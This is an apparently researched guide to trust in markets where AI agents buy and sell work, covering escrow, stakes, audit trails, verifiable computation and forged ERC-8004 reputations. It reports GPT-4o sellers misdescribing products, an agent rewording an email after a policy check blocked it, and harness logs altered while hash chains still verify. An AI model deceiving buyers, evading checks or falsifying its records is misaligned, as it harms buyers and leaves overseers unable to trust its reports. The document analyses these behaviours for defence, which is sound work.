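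| Condition | Misdescribed products sold | Buyers' total gain | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pressure | 45.8 → 14.0 | $776 → $1,485 | $1,234 → $1,625 |
| Rising fees | 7.4 → 0.0 | $1,432 → $1,584 | $1,506 → $1,584 |
| Price war | 9.8 → 8.0 | $1,351 → $1,450 | $1,449 → $1,530 |
| Loan payment due | 9.6 → 1.0 | $1,447 → $1,565 | $1,543 → $1,575 |

Without pressure, warrants cut misdescribed products from 13% of sales to 3%, and both buyers and sellers did better. Most of the buyers' improvement came from sellers offering more good products, and honest sales of these rose from 216 to 365 a run. Less cheating accounted for only about 18% of the improvement.

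Pressure didn't make the sellers more honest, though the table may suggest it did. The first row isn't comparable with the rest because the sellers could exchange messages only in the pressure runs.

The price war is the one case where warrants made little difference to cheating. Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants are weakest when pressure squeezes profit margins. But the message didn't change any price or cost in the simulation, so it could have worked only through what the sellers believed. The number of misdescribed sales varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.6 without warrants and 7.8 with them, so five runs are too few to tell whether warrants had a small effect here or none.

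The profit figures also suggest that forfeits had less effect than the main result implies. With warrants and no pressure, the 14 misdescribed sales brought their sellers exactly $84, or the full $6 each. Misdescribed sales in the pressure runs also brought in the full $6 each. Either the totals leave out forfeits or no seller paid one. Most likely, the sellers who still cheated didn't attach warrants to those products.

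Sellers had no need to offer warrants, because the buyers bought everything on offer. Lei and colleagues point out that a rational cheat in this market would leave its false claims unwarranted and keep the $6. A seller that cared only about profit would have cheated on every sale, with or without warrants. GPT-4o cheated much less often, so it is a poor model of a seller that follows its incentives closely.

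The simulation by Lei and colleagues is decent evidence that telling GPT-4o about a penalty changes what it sells, but it doesn't show that the penalty made honesty more profitable than cheating. A newer model may be quicker to find that it can cheat without a warrant. Lei and colleagues describe their results as directional evidence, which seems about right for five runs of ten rounds with one model.

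A buyer's agent can close this loophole by refusing any claim of high quality that has no warrant attached. Lei and colleagues show that if buyers do this and challenge every false claim, honest sellers attach warrants and cheating is unprofitable. The forfeit applies in the same round, so this works even on a last job.

### Evidence from human buyers

In *Market Design Interventions for Safer Agentic AI*, Mehta, Nichols and colleagues (2025) had people buy from AI sellers and found that staked claims limited the sellers' deception. Both this paper and their working paper on truth warrants report 250 participants and about 5,000 rounds, so they probably describe the same experiment and shouldn't count as separate confirmations.

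In the working paper, half the participants entered a market with seller ratings, and the other half entered one that also had optional warrants. Each participant played up to seven rounds as a buyer, choosing from seven products all advertised as high quality. Sellers could drop a badly rated brand for free, so the experiment allowed whitewashing.

The warrant acted like insurance. Without a warrant, a product cost 10 and was worth 14 if the seller's claim was true or 6 if it was false, so the buyer gained or lost 4. With a warrant, the product cost 12, and a cheated buyer could recover 8. Apart from the small challenge fee, the buyer gained 2 whether the seller was honest or not. On these figures, a buyer should pay extra for the warrant if it thinks the seller is less than 75% likely to be honest.

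Products with warrants sold better, and sellers made their first sale more than three rounds sooner. This is encouraging for honest newcomers, because a stake gives them something to offer before they have a record. According to the working paper, warrants were also nearly twice as effective as reputation at increasing sales. But this compares having a warrant with gaining one net positive rating, so it would be fairer to say that a warrant increased sales about as much as two such ratings. The experiment also randomised which market people entered, but not which products carried warrants.

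Mehta and colleagues had a perfect adjudicator settle every dispute, rather than the jury of users they envision for a real market. Their results therefore show how people might respond to warrants that always work.

In *Reputation and Regulations*, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2016) studied what happened when eBay, which already gave badges to reputable sellers, added a buyer-protection programme. They report that buyers then paid a smaller premium for the badge, sellers' quality improved, low-quality sellers left at a higher rate, and the market became more efficient.

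The smaller premium is what we would expect from the $100 job, since a buyer that can get its money back has less reason to pay for a seller's good reputation. The improvement in quality suggests that refunds also changed how sellers behaved or which sellers stayed. This is probably the best evidence that refunds help in practice, because it comes from people spending their own money. But eBay could exclude bad sellers from a market they valued, which an escrow program alone can't do.

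### Late faults and larger losses

An evaluator can see immediately that a file is missing, but the buyer may need a month to discover that the seller guessed half the missing values. Suppose a superficial job costs the seller $10 and gets past the evaluator 60% of the time. The seller expects to make $50 from it, compared with $30 from doing the job properly, so escrow doesn't deter superficial work.

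The buyer could hold back $50 until it has used the data for a month. If the faults always show by then, the superficial job brings the seller only $20 on average. But an honest seller would have to trust the buyer to pay the rest, because the first $50 doesn't cover its $70 of work. ERC-8183 pays out all or nothing, so the two sides would need a separate job for the second payment.

Escrow can return at most the $100 the buyer put in. If the seller also needs the password whose misuse would cost the buyer $200, the expected loss with escrow is $210 and the trust threshold is 81%, only slightly lower than the 86% without escrow.

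The buyer would usually do better not to hand over the password. If it spent $10 preparing a separate copy of the data for the seller to work on, its gain would fall to $40 and its expected loss would be $20, so the threshold would be 33%. A $200 stake payable to the buyer, with the same 95% chance of a correct verdict, would lower the threshold to 29% without that preparation. But the seller would have to lock up $200 to earn $30, and it could wait until it got the stake back before misusing the password.

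A refund doesn't replace the missing dataset either. If missing a deadline would cost the buyer $60, the expected loss with escrow rises from $10 to $70 and the threshold from 17% to 58%. The buyer can leave enough time to hire someone else, but a seller may charge more for a faster job.

### False disputes and biased evaluators

A buyer might also cheat by claiming that good work was bad, hoping to keep both the dataset and the money. If the evaluator wrongly agrees 10% of the time, a false dispute costs $5 and returns $10 on average. A selfish buyer would then dispute every job, and the seller's average profit would fall from $30 to $20. If honest sellers lost their payment more than 25% of the time, they would do better to deliver nothing and make an average of $5.

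One remedy is a $10 deposit that the buyer loses if its dispute fails. A false dispute then costs the buyer $4 on average. A buyer with a genuine complaint wins 95% of the time, so the deposit adds only 50 cents to its expected loss. The deposit may still discourage some honest buyers that distrust the evaluator.

The seller can also send the dataset to the evaluator, who passes it on only after approving it. A buyer that wins a false dispute then gets back its $100 but not the dataset, which leaves it worse off than if it had accepted the work. But the evaluator has to see the data, which may be confidential, and the buyer can't point out faults that only it would recognise.

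Neither TruthMarketTwin nor the experiment with human buyers tested false disputes, because the adjudicator in both always knew the truth. Designers shouldn't assume that AI buyers would be more honest about disputes than AI sellers are about their products.

Evaluators can have their own reasons to favour one side. In the sample code for ERC-8183, an evaluator can earn a percentage of the price, but only if it approves the work. With a 2% fee, it would get $2 for approving the dataset and nothing for rejecting it. An evaluator that wants repeat business from the buyer may instead favour rejection. A flat fee for either verdict removes the first bias, but the buyer then has to pay the fee even when it gets a refund.

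In the discussion thread for *ERC-8183*, a developer promoting a project called AgentBond proposes another option, a panel of three reviewers who examine contested work and decide by majority. If each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. Three reviewers at $2 each would cost $6, which is a lot on a job that earns the seller $30, so it makes sense to use them only for disputes. The mistakes may not be independent, though, because three agents running on the same model could easily make the same one. Paying for three reviewers instead of one would then add very little accuracy.

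### Money that sits idle

Under ERC-8183, a buyer can't withdraw its deposit, so a seller that accepts the job and does nothing can tie up the $100 until the deadline, unless the evaluator rejects the job first. A short deadline limits this delay but makes it more likely that a seller will finish the work and go unpaid because the evaluator was slow. The two sides could agree on a short period for the work and a separate one for the verdict, but the standard has only one deadline.

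Stakes tie up the seller's money instead. A data-cleaning firm with 500 prepaid jobs in progress would need $35,000 to stake $70 on each. A large firm may easily afford this, but an honest newcomer may not, so higher stakes could leave buyers with fewer sellers to choose from.

Using a single $70 stake for all 500 jobs would be much cheaper, but it would protect almost nobody. The seller could cheat every buyer at once, avoid $35,000 of work and forfeit only $70. A shared stake has to grow with the amount of prepaid work the seller hasn't finished. Alternatively, a guarantor could put up the money for a fee. It would have to check the seller's finances and honesty itself, and honest sellers' fees would cover its losses on the sellers it misjudged.

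The buyer can also ask for a smaller stake if the seller has something else to lose. A seller that would lose $40 of future profit by cheating needs to stake only $30 to bring its total loss to $70. The buyer should accept the smaller stake only if it has good reason to think that cheating would end that profit.

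## Using audit trails and checks of the work

A stake deters cheating only if someone notices the cheating and can prove who did it. The example of a $70 stake in a $100 job assumed that this always happens. But a seller may fill in missing values with guesses that nobody checks for months, or copy a password and misuse it much later. A good audit trail and direct checks of the work both raise the chance of catching such a seller.

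### What a useful trail records

Suppose the seller's agent has a password to the buyer's customer database, and a month later someone is selling the customers' phone numbers. A log entry that reads "queried database, success" would be almost useless, because the buyer needs to know which agent ran the query, who authorised it, exactly what it asked for and what it got back.

| Field | Entry for one step of the $100 job |
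|---|---|
| Who acted | The seller's cleaning agent, version 2.4 |
| On whose authority | The buyer's permission to read the customer table until Friday |
| Input | The exact query |
| Result | 4,210 rows returned, with a digital fingerprint of the file |
| Time | 14:02:11 on 3 March |
| Parent task | The buyer's cleaning order |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends similar fields for calls between agents, including a link to the parent task so that an investigator can trace the work to whoever ordered it.

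A list of completed actions can still mislead. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sends an email after a person approves it. If the trail lists only the approval and the sending, an auditor won't see that a policy check had blocked an earlier version and the agent had reworded it. A trail should therefore include refusals, failed attempts and retries.

An approval is much better evidence if a system separate from the agent records it before the action, along with the details that matter. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm claims that a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a user's confirmation, but the server that issues permissions had no approval for that recipient and attachment. The paper treats this as a breach of the firm's policy.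 The confirmation shows only that the agent's own interface recorded a click.

### How a log reveals later changes

A hash function turns any file into a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the file changes. In a hash-chained log, each entry contains the fingerprint of the entry before it. If the seller edits entry 40, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 41. Updating entry 41 to match changes that entry's fingerprint too, which breaks the link to entry 42, and so on to the end of the log. Digital signatures show which key signed the entries.

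A seller that holds the signing key can still rewrite everything from entry 40 onwards and sign it again. To guard against this, the seller can regularly send the latest fingerprint somewhere outside its control, such as to the buyer, a timestamping service or a blockchain. A rewritten chain won't match the fingerprints already sent, although the seller can still alter anything it has added since the last one. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) discusses several options for where to send the fingerprints.

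Audit trails and checks can be fast. Nian and colleagues found that checking an agent's actions before they ran and writing tamper-evident records added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

### Why an intact log can still be wrong

A hash chain protects a log entry only after it has been written. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on a harness, the software that runs an agent's model and usually writes its log. They made the harness leave one of the model's replies out of the log in 14 runs and add a made-up sentence in 14 others. The log's hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

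Records also go wrong when nobody is trying to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, left some of the model's tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

Reading the log more carefully doesn't help much. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked AI models and people to identify the altered records. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, voting in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals.

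A second record worked far better. Dai and colleagues kept a separate ledger of the harness's messages to and from the model and of the processes it started, then checked the ledger and the harness's log against each other. On 84 new runs, with the rules fixed in advance, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms. The runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, and the ledger's operator was honest. If the seller ran both the agent and the ledger, the buyer would again have to trust the seller.

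In the $100 job, the buyer may already have a second record, because its own database can log every query made with the password. If the database shows four queries and the seller's log shows three, one query is unaccounted for. The buyer should also give each seller a separate password, or it may not be able to tell who made the fourth query.

Zhao and colleagues prove that if an agent could have broken a rule without changing any independent record, its own log can't establish that it always followed the rule, even if the entries are signed and hash-chained. Proving a breach is easier, because one well-documented case is enough. A buyer should therefore give more weight to a log that exposes cheating than to one that appears to rule it out.

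### How large a stake partial checking needs

Let *d* be the chance that the buyer catches a cheat and can prove it, and *k* the stake the seller then forfeits. A seller that takes the $100 and does nothing makes 100 − *dk* on average, while an honest seller makes $30. Honesty pays at least as well when

*k* ≥ 70 / *d*.

| Chance of catching and proving cheating | Stake needed in the $100 job |
|---|---|
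| 100% | $70 |
| 70% | $100 |
| 50% | $140 |
| 25% | $280 |
| 10% | $700 |

If the buyer catches half of all cheating, the seller needs to stake $140. A seller that has only $100 to lose would make an average of $50 by cheating, so it would cheat if it cared only about money. Threatening it with a larger penalty wouldn't help, because it couldn't pay.

The buyer can respond by risking less at a time. It could pay $50 for half the dataset and check that half before paying for the rest. Cheating on either half would save the seller $35 of work, so a $70 stake would be enough at a 50% chance of detection. Any future profit the seller would lose if caught also counts towards the stake.

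If neither option is available, the buyer has to rely on the seller's honesty. The $100 stake still works as partial insurance if the buyer receives it, reducing the buyer's average loss from cheating to $50 and its trust threshold to 50%.

Larger stakes also make errors in the check more expensive for honest sellers. If an honest seller is wrongly found to have cheated with probability *e*, the stake has to be at least 70 / (*d* − *e*). With *d* at 50% and *e* at 10%, that is $175, and an honest seller loses an average of $17.50 of its $30 profit to false findings. With *e* at 20%, the stake would be about $233 and the average loss about $47, so no honest seller would take the job.

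Checking every job may not be worth the cost either. Suppose a check costs $20 and always finds cheating, while tying up a stake costs 5% of its value. Checking every job with a $70 stake costs $23.50 a job. Checking a random half with a $140 stake costs $17, and checking a random fifth with a $350 stake costs $21.50. Random checks work only if the seller can't tell in advance which jobs the buyer will check.

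The buyer can also check a random sample of the work within each job. A small sample is good at catching a seller that made up much of the work, but much worse at catching one that made up a little. If the seller made up half the rows, a sample of 20 would miss the problem only about once in a million times. If it made up 5% of them, the sample would miss the problem 36% of the time.

### What more audits did in Indonesia

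Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, tested the effect of audits in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with government money. Before construction began, he told randomly selected villages that government auditors would definitely inspect their project. The other villages faced the usual audit chance of about 4%.

To measure theft, Olken's engineers dug into the finished roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. His team also surveyed local prices and wages, then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village claimed to have spent. They built test roads to allow for materials that are normally lost during construction.

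In villages without a guaranteed audit, 27.7% of the spending on the main road items was missing, compared with 19.2% in the audited villages. This difference of 8.5 percentage points narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5% level (p = 0.058). When Olken included smaller works such as culverts, the difference was 9.1 points and significant (p = 0.034). One analysis of the roads alone gave a difference of 4.8 points, which was not significant. Olken concludes that audits cut missing spending by about eight points, or roughly 30%. Audits probably did reduce missing spending, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

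The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, and villages that had already been audited didn't do significantly better than those still waiting for their first audit. The threat of an audit therefore seems to have mattered more than any corrections the auditors made.

Almost a fifth of the money still went missing when an audit was certain. The auditors found a problem in 90% of villages, but it was usually a breach of procedure, such as a missing receipt, rather than proof of theft. Prosecutions were rare. So *d* in the formula was far below 100% even though an audit was certain, and the penalty was often small too. The audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years. An estimated 6% of spending went missing there, which suggests that audits deter more when getting caught has worse consequences.

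Some of the misconduct may have shifted to hiring for the road, which the auditors didn't examine. Relatives of village officials were eight percentage points more likely to have paid work on the project in audited villages than in the others, and relatives of the project head were 14 points more likely. About 30% of all households surveyed had such work. Olken suspects that jobs for relatives partly replaced theft, but he notes that officials facing an audit may simply have wanted workers they could rely on.

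A buyer's agent should likewise expect sellers to adapt to its checks. If it always counts duplicate rows, a dishonest seller will remove the duplicates and fill in missing values with guesses. The agent should therefore vary what it checks.

Olken also tried inviting hundreds of villagers to the meetings where officials had to account for the money. This had little effect on total missing spending but reduced missing wages, possibly because workers had a personal reason to pursue them. As with the medieval merchants, people seem to check more carefully when they benefit from doing so.

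Olken told Conner (2007), in *Crushing Corruption*, that a prominent letter warning of a 20% chance of an audit would also make people more accountable. That is plausible, but his experiment compared only a 4% chance of an audit with a 100% chance.

### Four ways to check the work

A buyer might check how the seller produced the dataset, or whether the dataset is any good.

| Method | What it establishes | Cost | What it leaves open |
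|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the computation | The stated program and inputs give this output | About one extra run for each job checked | Whether the output is good |
| Hardware attestation | Particular software ran on a protected chip | Usually a modest slowdown | Flaws in the chip, and whether the output is good |
| Cryptographic proof | The output came from the stated computation | Very high for large models | Whether the inputs were true and the output is good |
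| Human review | A person judged the work acceptable | The reviewer's time | Mistakes, bias and anything the reviewer didn't examine |

Repeating every computation would roughly double the computing bill. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system that accepts results by default, repeats the computation only if someone challenges it, and penalises an operator that cheated. This normally costs about as much as running the model once. But the chance of catching a cheat then depends on whether anyone has a reason to challenge the result. The checker also needs the same model and inputs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that customers of a closed commercial model never have its weights, the learned numbers that determine what it does.

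With hardware attestation, a protected chip signs a report of which software it is running. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) cites tests in which computation on protected hardware took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as ordinary computation, though the tests used small, older image-recognition models. Song notes that the customer still has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware, and trust the chip to resist attacks that extract its secrets.

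A cryptographic proof can avoid that trust and keep the model's weights secret, but it requires far more computation. *DiFR* (2025) reports that an earlier system took 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Song reports that the most efficient full-proof system he knows of takes about 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to process its prompt. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) still describes proofs as computationally demanding to generate.

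Song's own system proves only a random sample of the computation, which takes less work. Under its default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong, measured by cost, and still pass. The sampling is enough to catch a provider that secretly uses a cheaper model for a whole response, but not one that cuts corners on a smaller part of it.

A proof that a program ran correctly doesn't show that its answer was good. Suppose the seller promises to use a particular model to fill in missing birth dates, and the model invents 300 plausible ones. Repeating the computation gives the same dates, the hardware report is genuine and the proof is valid. Someone has to compare the dates with the customers' original forms to find the mistake. Song's system also doesn't guarantee that information from outside tools is true.

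These technical checks are therefore most useful when the buyer is paying for a particular computation, such as access to an expensive model. For data cleaning, the buyer should usually focus its checks on the dataset.

A person can judge qualities that are hard to write a test for, but even experts may disagree. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that disputes over subjective work can arise even with precise criteria. Human review is also expensive for a $100 job, so it makes sense to save it for samples and disputes.

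AI reviewers are cheaper and can be good at finding faults. In the tests by Dai and colleagues, three models correctly named the fault that an agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs. But they overstated the share of their evidence that had independent support by 18 to 55 percentage points.

The validation registry in ERC-8004, an Ethereum standard, can record the results of any of these methods as a score from 0 to 100. The owner or operator of the agent being checked requests the check and names the validator, so a seller could choose a lenient one. Before relying on a score of 100, the buyer's agent should find out who gave it, what they checked and what they would lose by being wrong.

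### Who is responsible when agents hire other agents

Suppose the seller's agent passes the cleaning job to a second firm's agent, which hires a third firm's agent to look up postcodes, and that agent leaks the customer list. The buyer may never have heard of the firm responsible.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability follow the contracts. The buyer claims from the seller, the seller claims from the second firm, and the second firm claims from the third. Each firm also checks the work it ordered and passes signed evidence of that check back up the chain. The buyer has to pursue only one company, but this doesn't help much if that company can't pay.

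To recover their own losses, the firms need to know what happened further down the chain. *SARC* (2026) recommends that every entry in the audit trail identify who requested, planned and carried out an action, which tool they used, and whose authority and rules applied. A summary such as "the agent decided to share the file" omits most of this.

It is harder to prove which person originally authorised an action. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no protocol can yet do this for a specific action by a specific agent three or four steps down a chain of delegation. *HDP* (2026) adds that an agent may be unable to tell a genuine delegated instruction from one inserted by an attacker, and proposes signed tokens to connect each action to a person's approval.

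If only the subcontractor signs a handover, a thief who steals its key can claim that any firm hired the subcontractor. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) shows that requiring the hiring firm's signature as well prevents this. The two signatures are good evidence of who hired whom, but not of whether either agent behaved well.

Long subcontracting chains also weaken deterrence. If each of three firms independently has an 80% chance of keeping a usable record, all three records will be usable only about 51% of the time. If proving a $70 theft of work requires all three, the stake needed to deter it rises from about $88 with one firm to about $137. The buyer can avoid most of this problem by making the seller answer for its subcontractors and forbidding it to pass on the password.

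### Keeping records without exposing everything

A log of every query and result would contain a second copy of the customer database, which might be easier to steal than the original. The log may also reveal prompts or methods that the seller doesn't want competitors to see.

Zhao and colleagues recommend that an independent record keep only the fields needed to settle whether someone broke the rules, with limits on who can read it and for how long. For the $100 job, the log could list the row numbers and the type of change the agent made to each row, without any names or phone numbers. It could also include fingerprints of the files before and after cleaning. In a dispute, the buyer can show the original file to an evaluator, who checks that it matches the fingerprint.

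A fingerprint doesn't always hide the data it was made from. Someone could calculate the fingerprint of every possible phone number and look for a match, so the agent should add a long random value to the data before fingerprinting it and keep that value private. ERC-8004 notes that nobody can delete fingerprints published on a blockchain, which protects the audit trail but could be awkward if a customer later asks the firm to erase every trace of their data.

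Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a computation followed a rule without revealing the private data. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* reports proofs that took less than a second for models that work on tables of data. Such proofs could suit a narrow rule, such as a limit on how many records an agent changes, but somebody still has to turn the rule into a precise calculation.

The law may require agents to keep some records. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically. Zhao and colleagues give the starting dates as December 2027 for listed high-risk uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim, and many purchasing agents may not count as high-risk. The buyer and seller should therefore agree before payment on what each will record, who can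 see it and when they will delete it. A log that the seller deletes after a week is of little use if faults in the data can take a month to appear.

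## Detecting forged reputations and credentials

A seller that can falsify its own log can also invent customers. A high score, a badge or a long list of past jobs supports trust only if it is harder for dishonest sellers to get than for honest ones.

### How much forgery a score can survive

In the earlier market, half the sellers are honest, and 90% of the honest sellers and 10% of the dishonest ones have high scores, so a seller with a high score is 90% likely to deliver. But dishonest sellers could start buying good ratings.

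As before, *π* is the share of sellers who are honest, and *h* and *d* are the shares of honest and dishonest sellers with high scores. Among high scorers, the odds of honesty are *hπ* to *d*(1 − *π*). Paying in advance makes sense when these odds are at least *L* to *G*, the possible loss to the possible gain. The most forgery the buyer can tolerate is therefore

*d* = *h* × *π*/(1 − *π*) × *G*/*L*.

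For the $100 job, the threshold is 0.9 × 1 × 0.5, or 45%. If more than 45% of dishonest sellers have high scores, a high score no longer justifies paying in advance.

| Share of sellers who are honest | Most forgery the $100 job can tolerate | Most forgery if the seller also needs the password |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 4% |
| 50% | 45% | 15% |
| 80% | Any amount | 60% |

(In the bottom row, the $100 job is worth paying for even without a score, because 80% is above the 67% threshold.)

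If forgery is so cheap that every dishonest seller forges a high score, a high scorer in the evenly split market is only 47% likely to deliver. A seller picked at random is slightly more likely to deliver, at 50%, because every dishonest seller has a high score but only 90% of honest sellers do.

If an agent follows a fixed rule such as "trust anyone above 90", a forger who knows the rule knows exactly what score to fake. Human shoppers apply their rules inconsistently, but a thousand copies of the same purchasing agent will all accept the same forged score. Keeping the rule secret probably won't help for long, since a forger can work it out from which sellers get hired.

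### What ERC-8004 records

In ERC-8004, an agent's entry in the identity registry links to a file describing its services, and a separate reputation registry collects feedback. The reputation registry accepts ratings from any wallet (a blockchain account controlled with a secret key) except those of the agent's owner and approved operators.

Each rating permanently records the wallet that sent it, according to *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), Quicknode's documentation for its explorer of the registries. Nobody can post from someone else's wallet without its key. Reviewers can withdraw their own ratings, but the withdrawal stays visible. This protects against a dishonest site operator better than an ordinary review site does.

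One person can open as many wallets as they like. In a Sybil attack, one party runs many identities that pass for independent participants. The blockchain correctly records which wallet sent each rating, but doesn't show whether the same person owns several of those wallets.

A draft of the standard published by Ethereum required an agent to authorise each reviewer in advance and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The deployed contract has neither rule. Authorisation would have made it harder for strangers to sabotage an agent's reputation, but a dishonest seller could have approved its own spare wallets as reviewers and refused the buyers it cheated. Dropping the authorisation requirement was probably the right choice, though it lets anyone who pays a transaction fee post a review.

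### What the ratings look like in practice

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected the registrations and ratings on three blockchains from the registries' launch until 13 May 2026. They also collected the files these entries linked to and data on payments made through x402, a protocol for paying over the web in digital currency. They found no validation registry running on the main networks during this period.

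| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Ratings with no evidence of a transaction | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
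| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing these | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the registered agents seem to be placeholders. One stock description of a trading agent appears on 49,187 entries, or 28% of the total. Even the 3%, 4% and 15% may overstate the share of working agents, because a service that an agent declares in its file may not work.

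Xiong and colleagues counted a rating as having evidence if its supporting file named a payment or a task. On Base, they also checked whether reviewers had ever sent the kind of digital-dollar transfer that x402 uses. Only 6.2% of reviewers had, and those reviewers wrote 5.1% of the ratings. Some of the others may have paid in another way or from another wallet, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

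The cost of forgery is low partly because most agents have so few ratings. If an agent has *n* ratings that average *m*, and ratings can't exceed 100, raising its average to a target *t* takes

*n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings averaging 80 would need ten more to reach 90, which would cost about 3 cents on Base. The median agent needed only one. Between 68% and 88% of agents, depending on the chain, needed five or fewer. Setting a stricter cutoff hardly helps, because more than 60% of agents could still reach 95 with five perfect ratings.

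Ratings can exceed 100 because the contract accepts almost any number. Its built-in summary is a plain average, so a single extreme rating can cancel out more than 1,500 good ones. A median would be much harder to move. The registry also mixes different kinds of information in the same field. Most values above 100 on Base were revenue reports, so an agent that averages everything could mistake a seller's income for its quality. On Ethereum, some reviewers used a five-point scale under the same label that others used for a hundred-point scale.

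These markets are still tiny. Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. Even $0.70 is 259 times the cost of moving a score. The study is strong evidence that the scores are easy to forge, but Xiong and colleagues didn't test whether manipulated scores had caused buyers to lose money.

### Tracing reviewers to a common funder

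A new wallet needs currency to pay transaction fees, and somebody has to send it. Xiong and colleagues traced each reviewer's wallet to its first funder and flagged reviewers that shared one. They also linked wallets across chains. They left out funders that were smart contracts, since these may be shared infrastructure.

Sharing a funder isn't proof of fraud. An exchange may pay withdrawals to thousands of unrelated customers from one ordinary wallet. A platform may cover new users' first fees, and some platforms already register agents in bulk and transfer them to other people. Xiong and colleagues give no false-positive rate, so the flagged shares are better treated as suspected coordination than as a count of fake reviewers.

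Some of the reported behaviour is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets. Each wallet gave ten perfect scores to ten agents, and 79 of them never made another transaction. The shared-funder rule would have missed this group because a contract funded the wallets, so the method can undercount as well as overcount.

Other cases are less clear. On BNB Smart Chain, one funder financed 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the chain's total. Nearly three-quarters of those ratings were exactly 70, an unlikely score for agents to buy for themselves. Where agents on that chain had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones typically lowered their averages. This looks more like an automated rating service than a campaign to make bad sellers look good. On Ethereum, by contrast, flagged ratings were most common among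 agents with a valid file and a declared service. Where those agents had both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ones raised the median score by about 16 points.

Evidence of payment doesn't prove that a rating is genuine. On Base, 92.6% of the ratings that cited a payment came from flagged reviewers, the same share as for ratings without evidence. At least 600 of these flagged ratings cited a payment that took place, though not necessarily one from the reviewer to the agent. The flagged reviewers may include sellers who bought from themselves or real customers who shared a funder.

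Twenty wallets with one owner amount to one opinion, whether the owner is a fraud or a monitoring service, so the buyer's agent can count each cluster once instead of deleting it. Xiong and colleagues similarly suggest capping each cluster's influence. This would still undercount an exchange's unrelated customers. It would also catch fewer forgers once they knew about it, because they could fund their wallets from different places.

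Supporters of ERC-8004 can reply that it was not meant to produce a trustworthy score. Ethereum's draft acknowledges that Sybil attacks are possible and relies on other services to judge the reviewers. CryptoSlate describes the standard as a shared source of events from which marketplaces and insurers can compute their own measures of trust. The deployed summary function requires the caller to choose which reviewers to include. Quicknode already gives less weight to ratings from wallets with little history.

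This is a fair defence of the standard, but it doesn't help a buyer that reads the raw average. The standard relies on systems for judging reviewers, and according to Xiong and colleagues, those systems don't exist yet. A buyer that uses a private scoring service instead has to trust that service, so it should find out how the service filters reviewers and whether sellers pay it.

### Fake shops, easy jobs and patient cheats

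A forger may not need a rating system to fake a reputation. A fake shop can copy a real firm's logo, product pages and customer reviews. If a chatbot answers shopping questions by reading web pages, it may recommend the shop because its pages fit the question. The recommendation looks like an independent opinion, but it may be based entirely on text the seller posted. Asking a second chatbot adds little evidence if it reads the same pages.

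An agent that looks for bargains is especially exposed to fake shops. Suppose 5% of the shops a chatbot suggests are fake, and fake shops always quote slightly less than real ones. An agent that picks a shop at random has a 95% chance of finding a real one. If it compares ten shops and picks the cheapest, it finds a real one only if all ten are real. The chance of that is about 60%, below the 67% threshold for the $100 job.

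The agent should therefore treat a chatbot's recommendation as a lead and check it against a source the shop doesn't control. It can look up the shop's web address in a company register or in its principal's past invoices. Because a shop can display a certificate or badge it was never given, the agent should confirm either one with the organisation that issued it, using contact details found outside the shop's site.

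A seller can also build a misleading record by doing lots of easy work. Suppose it completes 300 simple file conversions at $2 each without a mistake, then takes on ten data-cleaning jobs and fails four. Its overall success rate is 98.7%, but a buyer who needs data cleaning should care about its 60% success rate on those jobs. Every rating is genuine and comes from a different customer, so filtering out Sybil identities wouldn't change the result.

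The seller may even have profited from building this record. If each conversion cost it $1, it made $300 while improving its score. The buyer's agent should judge the seller on past jobs similar to the one it is bidding for, and be suspicious if it did many easy jobs just before it started bidding for expensive ones. The agent can also test the seller on a small sample of the buyer's data for which it already knows the right answers. A good result shows that the seller can do the work, but not that it will do it honestly once it has been paid.

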